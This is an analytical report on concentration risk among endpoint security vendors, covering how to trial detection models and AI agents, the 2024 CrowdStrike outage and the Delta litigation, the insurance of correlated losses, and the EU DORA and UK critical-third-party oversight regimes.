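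How the companies split their machines between vendors matters for the same reason. The most common method in the survey was to split them by environment, with separate products for office, cloud and remote machines. Other companies split them by operating system. Both methods are easy to manage, but they tend to leave all the machines that do one job with the same vendor. The airline in the example would have all its scheduling servers on one product.

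Palo Alto Networks also recommends feeding both products' data into one analysis system, and says companies that do this have less trouble with excess alerts. This would make Bulgaria's problem less likely. It would also add a component that both products share, although both sensors would keep blocking malware if that component failed.

Two vendors may also share suppliers. In Help Net Security's *A four-week plan to tackle vendor concentration risk* (2026), Guilliano Molaire, founder of a company that sells login services, suggests listing the direct vendors, then tracing what each runs on until about five critical suppliers remain. A buyer could do this before paying for a second security product.

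### Safeguards for models and agents

A new detection model needs a different trial from a new driver, because its mistakes don't crash anything. A small trial can reveal a large increase in false alarms, but not a modest loss of detection. Suppose a vendor tries a new version on 100 customers who each face one real attack a month. If the new version misses 2% of attacks and the old one missed 1%, the expected number of misses rises from one to two a month, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

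The vendor can test for missed attacks by replaying recorded ones. In a replay of 10,000 attacks, misses would rise from 100 to 200, which is easy to notice. But the recordings contain only attacks that somebody eventually found. The vendor could also run the new version alongside the old one on live alerts, act only on the old version's verdicts, and have people examine the cases where the two disagree. This would catch many new mistakes before they did harm, but it would not catch mistakes that both versions make.

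A vendor can protect against silent changes to a foundation model by staying on one dated version, and can then expect its agent to behave much as it did in testing. The vendor still has to retest when the supplier retires that version, and a fixed version doesn't help if the supplier withdraws the model, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Staying on an old version of a malware classifier also leaves it open to known evasions.

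Limits on automatic isolation restrict how many machines a wrong verdict can affect once it has got through testing. In the earlier example, a cap of five machines per firm cut mistaken isolations from 20,000 to 4,250. But a cap for each firm isn't enough for a large vendor, because five machines at each of 10,000 customers is still 50,000 machines.

A vendor could therefore limit how many machines any one rule can isolate across all its customers. If its software normally isolates 1,000 machines a day, or about 42 an hour, the vendor could pause any rule that isolated 500 in an hour and ask a person to review it. An attacker might try to trip this limit before a real attack, so it would be safer to pause only the rule responsible and leave the others running.

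Vendors document these safeguards unevenly:

| Safeguard | Microsoft Defender | CrowdStrike | Arctic Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual release of detection content | Yes, starting with internal devices | Yes, since the 2024 outage | Monitors releases and can pause them |
| Customer can delay a new model or rule | Yes, for updates sent to the machine | Yes, for rules and on-sensor models | Yes, where supported |
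| Limit on automatic isolation | Workstations only, for a fixed period | Customer chooses which actions need no approval | Not in its deployment practices |

Arctic Wolf is unusually explicit about AI. It lists behavioural models among the updates it monitors for false alarms, and if an update goes wrong, it can correct the detection, suppress the alert or withdraw the content. But it describes region-by-region release only for software. ThreatDown, another vendor, lists phased releases and a "kill switch" for its products in general. WatchGuard's *Microsoft AMDR* describes the company's practices to show that it meets Microsoft's requirements, which suggests that those requirements have made vendors publish more.

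The deployment practices that Microsoft and Arctic Wolf describe cover software and detection content, but not the language-model agents that investigate alerts. Neither company describes trying a new agent on a few customers first, or limiting how many machines software may isolate across all customers. Both may do these things internally, but a customer would have to ask to find out.

Protection on the endpoint is better documented. Microsoft says its updates let Defender block new threats even when a machine can't reach the cloud, and Arctic Wolf supplies detection content to machines that are permanently offline. The nearest equivalents for the AI agents are CrowdStrike's use of several models and SentinelOne's choice of models. A customer could test such a fallback by asking the vendor to switch off the main model for an hour on a quiet day, then counting how many alerts the agent still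 closed and how many of those verdicts had changed.

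## Who pays for a shared failure, and what regulators require

CrowdStrike has recorded about $196 million in expenses from the July 2024 outage, after insurance. That is less than 4% of the $5.4 billion in losses that Parametrix estimated for large US companies alone. CrowdStrike's customers, their insurers and members of the public, such as stranded passengers, bore most of the rest.

### A cheap choice for one hospital and a costly one for its city

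Suppose a city has two hospitals, and the first uses vendor A, which fails in 2% of years. The second can also buy from A, or from vendor B, which is slightly worse and fails in 2.5% of years. A failure costs each affected hospital $10 million. If both go down together, patients have nowhere to go, which does another $50 million of harm to the public. If the two vendors fail independently, the expected annual costs are:

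| | Second hospital uses A | Second hospital uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both are down | 2% | 0.05% |
| The two hospitals' own losses | $400,000 | $450,000 |
| Harm to the public | $1,000,000 | $25,000 |
| Total | $1,400,000 | $475,000 |

The second hospital saves $50,000 a year by choosing A, but its choice costs the public $975,000. Economists call a cost like this an externality, because it falls on people outside the purchase. The hospital's managers needn't be careless for this to happen, since they chose the more reliable product.

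Choosing B helps less if the two vendors share weaknesses. With a correlation of 0.3 between their failures, B would reduce the public harm only to about $353,000. For firms in one supply chain, such as an airline and its airport, a shared vendor could still be better for the public.

A payment of a little over $50,000 a year could persuade the second hospital to switch, but no one has an obvious reason to offer it. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity and now heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, said in The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages* that individual companies will struggle to resist the economic forces behind concentration. He thinks reducing the risk will probably require government action.

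### What a vendor owes its customers

Courts could make vendors pay for the damage they cause, but software contracts usually cap the vendor's liability at some multiple of what the customer pays and exclude indirect losses such as lost revenue. Delta's contract with CrowdStrike capped each side's liability at twice the cost of the subscription. Fortune (2024) reported that CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability to Delta at less than $10 million, or under 2% of the $500 million that Delta said it had lost.

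There is a reasonable case for caps. Paying $5.4 billion in compensation would take most of CrowdStrike's annual subscription revenue, even at the company's present size. A vendor that faced such claims would have to charge much more or risk bankruptcy, which could leave its customers unprotected. But a vendor whose liability is capped has less reason to spend more on testing, because it pays for only a small part of the damage that testing would prevent.

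The cap in Delta's contract does not apply to gross negligence or intentional misconduct, so Delta's case depends heavily on proving one of them. Delta sued in a Georgia state court in October 2024. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let much of the suit proceed, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The main claims that survived her ruling were:

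- Gross negligence, because CrowdStrike allegedly sent out the update without adequate testing.
- Computer trespass, because it allegedly installed an unauthorised back door in Delta's computers and forced the update through it.
- A narrower fraud claim, that CrowdStrike had falsely promised not to install such a back door.

She dismissed fraud claims about statements made before June 2022, when the contract took effect.

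The ruling gives little indication of whether Delta will win. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes Ellerbe as saying she was applying "indulgent standards", as courts do at this stage. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* takes the ruling as a sign that the contract will limit damages to single-digit millions. That seems too confident, since the cap would not protect CrowdStrike if Delta proved gross negligence. In its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said that the two sides were still gathering evidence.

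Other people who lost money have had less success. Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike for negligence, but a federal court dismissed their case in June 2025 and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. According to CrowdStrike, the lower court held that a federal law on airline services overrides such state-law claims even when the defendant isn't an airline. In January 2026, a court also dismissed a suit by CrowdStrike's investors.

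CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* describes the company's settlement offers to customers as immaterial and says its insurance will cover them. The $196 million excludes the concessions CrowdStrike gave customers to keep their business, so the outage cost the company more than that. Even so, lawsuits have so far made CrowdStrike pay for little of the loss it caused.

Removing the caps would not fully solve the problem in the hospital example either. Vendor A would owe each hospital $10 million, but the $50 million of harm to patients would still fall on the public unless the patients could sue too.

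### Why correlated losses are hard to insure

An insurer can cover many separate losses cheaply because only a few happen in any year. If it covers 1,000 firms that each have a 2% chance per year of losing $1 million, it expects to pay $20 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed $31 million in fewer than one year in a hundred, so the insurer needs only about $11 million in reserve on top of the expected claims.

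If all 1,000 firms depend on one security vendor, the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $1 billion in the other. It must then have access to another $980 million. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer has to charge for it:

| | Independent losses | One shared vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per firm | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of reserves per firm | about $900 | about $78,000 |
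| Annual premium per firm | about $21,000 | about $98,000 |

Each firm faces the same risk in both cases, but insurance costs nearly five times as much in the second. Real insurers can lower this cost by combining the risk with unrelated ones, such as storms, or by selling part of it to other insurers. They can also limit how much they pay, which leaves more of the loss with the customer.

Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of its $5.4 billion loss estimate for the July 2024 outage, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion, because large companies' policies had high deductibles and low maximum payments. Many cyber policies also pay nothing for the first several hours of an outage. CyberCube, which models cyber losses, put insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Both firms made their estimates before insurers had settled most claims.

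United Airlines recovered a much larger share. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that United counted $113.7 million in covered losses and had to bear the first $50 million, which left $63.7 million, or 56%, for its insurers. United says seven of them paid, and in July 2026 it sued an eighth, Homesite, over the remaining $5 million. According to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*, Homesite replied that third parties had already fully compensated the airline.

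The disputed part of United's claim is the $20.4 million it gave stranded passengers in hotels, meals, cash and travel credits. United says federal rules required this and that it risked penalties of $75,000 per violation. Rules like these move some of the public's loss onto the airline that chose the vendor, which gives it more reason to prepare for a failure. Similar rules could make the hospitals bear some of their city's loss, which liability and insurance don't do.

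### What insurers know about shared suppliers

Modelling companies estimate correlated losses by treating a widely used supplier as a single point of failure. They work out which policyholders depend on it, then simulate an outage that hits all of them. An endpoint vendor is hard to model this way because scans from outside rarely detect its sensors. The length of the outage is also hard to predict, as the airlines' very different recovery times in July 2024 showed.

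Some insurers also use outside scans to decide whom to cover. *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026) describes a scan of 18,160 AI suppliers by Black Kite, which sells security ratings. Black Kite flagged a critical unpatched flaw at 34.2% of the suppliers, mostly by checking which software version they ran. It says several cyber insurers use its data, and that some refuse to cover a company whose score is too low.

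Those flags are often wrong. When Black Kite tested one of them directly, it confirmed that 963 companies were exposed and 1,059 were not, and it couldn't check another 880. It also found a known flaw in one workflow tool, n8n, at 93 AI companies. That finding is more useful for judging shared risk. An insurer can't learn from one supplier's score how many of its policyholders would fail with that supplier, and an excellent vendor used by 500 policyholders could threaten the insurer more than a poor one used by five.

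Insurers have begun to worry about shared AI models for the same reason. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies that exclude liabilities from AI. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses from one AI provider's mistake. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions.

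These exclusions concern claims against a company for harm done by its AI. They may not affect a cyber policy that covers the company's own downtime when a vendor's AI fails. But if insurers extended them to cyber policies, customers of AI-based security products would lose cover for the failures they would find hardest to absorb without insurance.

### What the EU and the UK can demand

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to assess whether they depend too heavily on one technology supplier, plan how they would leave it, and keep registers of their technology contracts. A bank can comply and still choose the same security vendor as every other bank, because it mainly assesses its own dependence.

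DORA also lets EU authorities directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. When deciding, the authorities consider how a supplier's failure would affect the financial system, how important its customers are, whether those customers need it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities began the designation process with the data in firms' registers. Each critical supplier gets a lead overseer from one of three EU authorities, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains.

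The overseer can audit the supplier, require incident reports and possibly inspect its premises, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. If the supplier refuses to cooperate, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company the size of CrowdStrike, the maximum fine would be roughly $170,000 a day.

The overseer has less power to change a product. It can recommend a staged rollout, for example, but the supplier may decline and explain why. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to stop using the supplier. They would probably hesitate to do that with a security vendor, since many banks would have to replace their sensors at once.

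The first list, published on 18 November 2025, has 19 companies, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them, along with data centre, telecoms and financial technology companies. Microsoft is the only leading endpoint vendor on the list. CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it, although it does include the three cloud companies, which host many of the foundation models that security vendors use.

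Morgan Lewis (2025), another law firm, argues that some suppliers missing from the list may meet the criteria, and points to a major outage at Cloudflare, which isn't on the list, on the day the list appeared. The authorities update the list every year, and Morgan Lewis suggests that they could meanwhile examine the subcontractors of designated companies. It is less clear how far they can control American companies. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list includes some EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

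The registers may turn out to be DORA's most useful contribution to this problem. They also cover important subcontractors, so the authorities could find out how many banks rely on the same foundation model through different security vendors, which individual buyers can't easily see. The authorities appear interested in such links, since EBA's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies* (2026) lists external dependencies and emerging technologies among the main vulnerabilities of the EU's financial system.

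The UK has a similar system for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then report serious incidents and test whether it could keep its services running in a crisis. Regulators can publicly criticise a supplier that breaks the rules or restrict its work for financial firms. The Treasury named five more suppliers in November 2026, bringing the total to nine under the joint oversight of three regulators (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

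Both systems protect finance. A hospital or airline that uses the same security vendor as a bank may benefit if regulators make the vendor more careful, but neither system covers the risk that two hospitals in one city would go down together.

### What US authorities did after July 2024

The US government investigated Delta's treatment of passengers more visibly than it investigated the vendor. The Transportation Department opened its investigation within days of the outage. Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration said it had closed the case without seeking penalties. The government concluded that Delta had adequately compensated passengers, according to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). The department said it had directed Delta to give customers adequate help and promptly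 tell them about their right to seek refunds, according to a statement quoted in Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta*.

This weakens the incentive that passenger rules give airlines. An airline that expects no penalty for cancelling 7,000 flights still loses revenue, but it has less reason to pay for a second vendor or better recovery plans.

Congress questioned a CrowdStrike executive about the outage in September 2024. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission have also asked the company for information about the outage and its revenue reporting. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which had examined the 2023 theft of email through Microsoft, might have produced a full public account of the outage, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

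None of these steps set a standard for how security vendors release updates. Since April 2025, Microsoft has imposed one on vendors that want to sign antivirus drivers for Windows. Its requirements are the closest American equivalent to a resilience rule for endpoint vendors, and Microsoft is also their largest competitor.

### Break up, regulate or leave alone

Supporters of competition remedies want fewer customers to depend on each vendor. Khan made this argument after the outage, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called on regulators to break up "digital monocultures". Tim Wu, a law professor who advised Presidents Obama and Biden, argued in 2014 for more competition at every level, even among encryption standards.

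Antitrust law may be of little use to regulators in endpoint security, which is not highly concentrated by US agencies' standards. Bundling is a more promising target. If Microsoft had to charge separately for Defender, rivals would find it easier to compete, and some buyers might choose differently. In the hospital example, a price difference of slightly more than $50,000 would be enough to change the hospital's choice. When regulators review CrowdStrike's proposed purchase of Zscaler, announced in November 2026, they could also consider how many customers it would leave with one supplier instead of two.

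Others would let vendors stay large but require them to limit the damage when they fail. Daniel suggests minimum standards for interoperability, "regional segmentation" and "graceful functional degradation", meaning that a system loses some functions instead of stopping altogether. For example, a sensor could disable a faulty rule and keep the computer running. Regional segmentation could still let all the hospitals in one area fail together. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, adds that organisations need backups and must test them.

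A third group would mostly rely on the market. Layton thinks the everyday protection large vendors provide outweighs their rare failures. Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security, calls monoculture an "inevitable reality", since there are only a few operating systems. She expected companies to start testing security updates themselves. The best evidence for this view is that CrowdStrike adopted staged releases within weeks of the outage, before any regulator required them.

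The three approaches would affect each kind of failure differently:

| Failure | Competition remedies | Resilience duties | Leaving it to the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | Fewer customers down each time, but more incidents | Staged releases and tested recovery limit the damage | Vendors may relax as memories of 2024 fade |
| Attacker inside a vendor | Fewer customers exposed through each vendor | Audits and incident reports could shorten the delay before discovery | Customers depend on what the vendor discloses |
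| Evasion or poisoning | Helps only if vendors use different models and data | Regulators could require tests for shared weaknesses | Buyers reward better detection only if they can recognise it |
| Loss of a foundation model | Little change if rivals use the same model | Regulators could require a tested fallback | Large customers may demand a fallback |

Resilience duties look like the best starting point because they address all four failures, keep the advantages of shared telemetry, and don't depend on finding the right number of vendors. Their main drawback is that compliance costs small vendors proportionally more than large ones, so badly designed rules could push more customers towards Microsoft and CrowdStrike. Regulators could reduce this effect by reserving the strictest duties for vendors that protect many critical organisations.

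Even strict duties on vendors would not stop the two hospitals from choosing the same vendor. A health authority that knew which vendor each hospital used could identify the few cities where a shared failure would leave patients with nowhere to go, and pay for a second vendor only in those cities.
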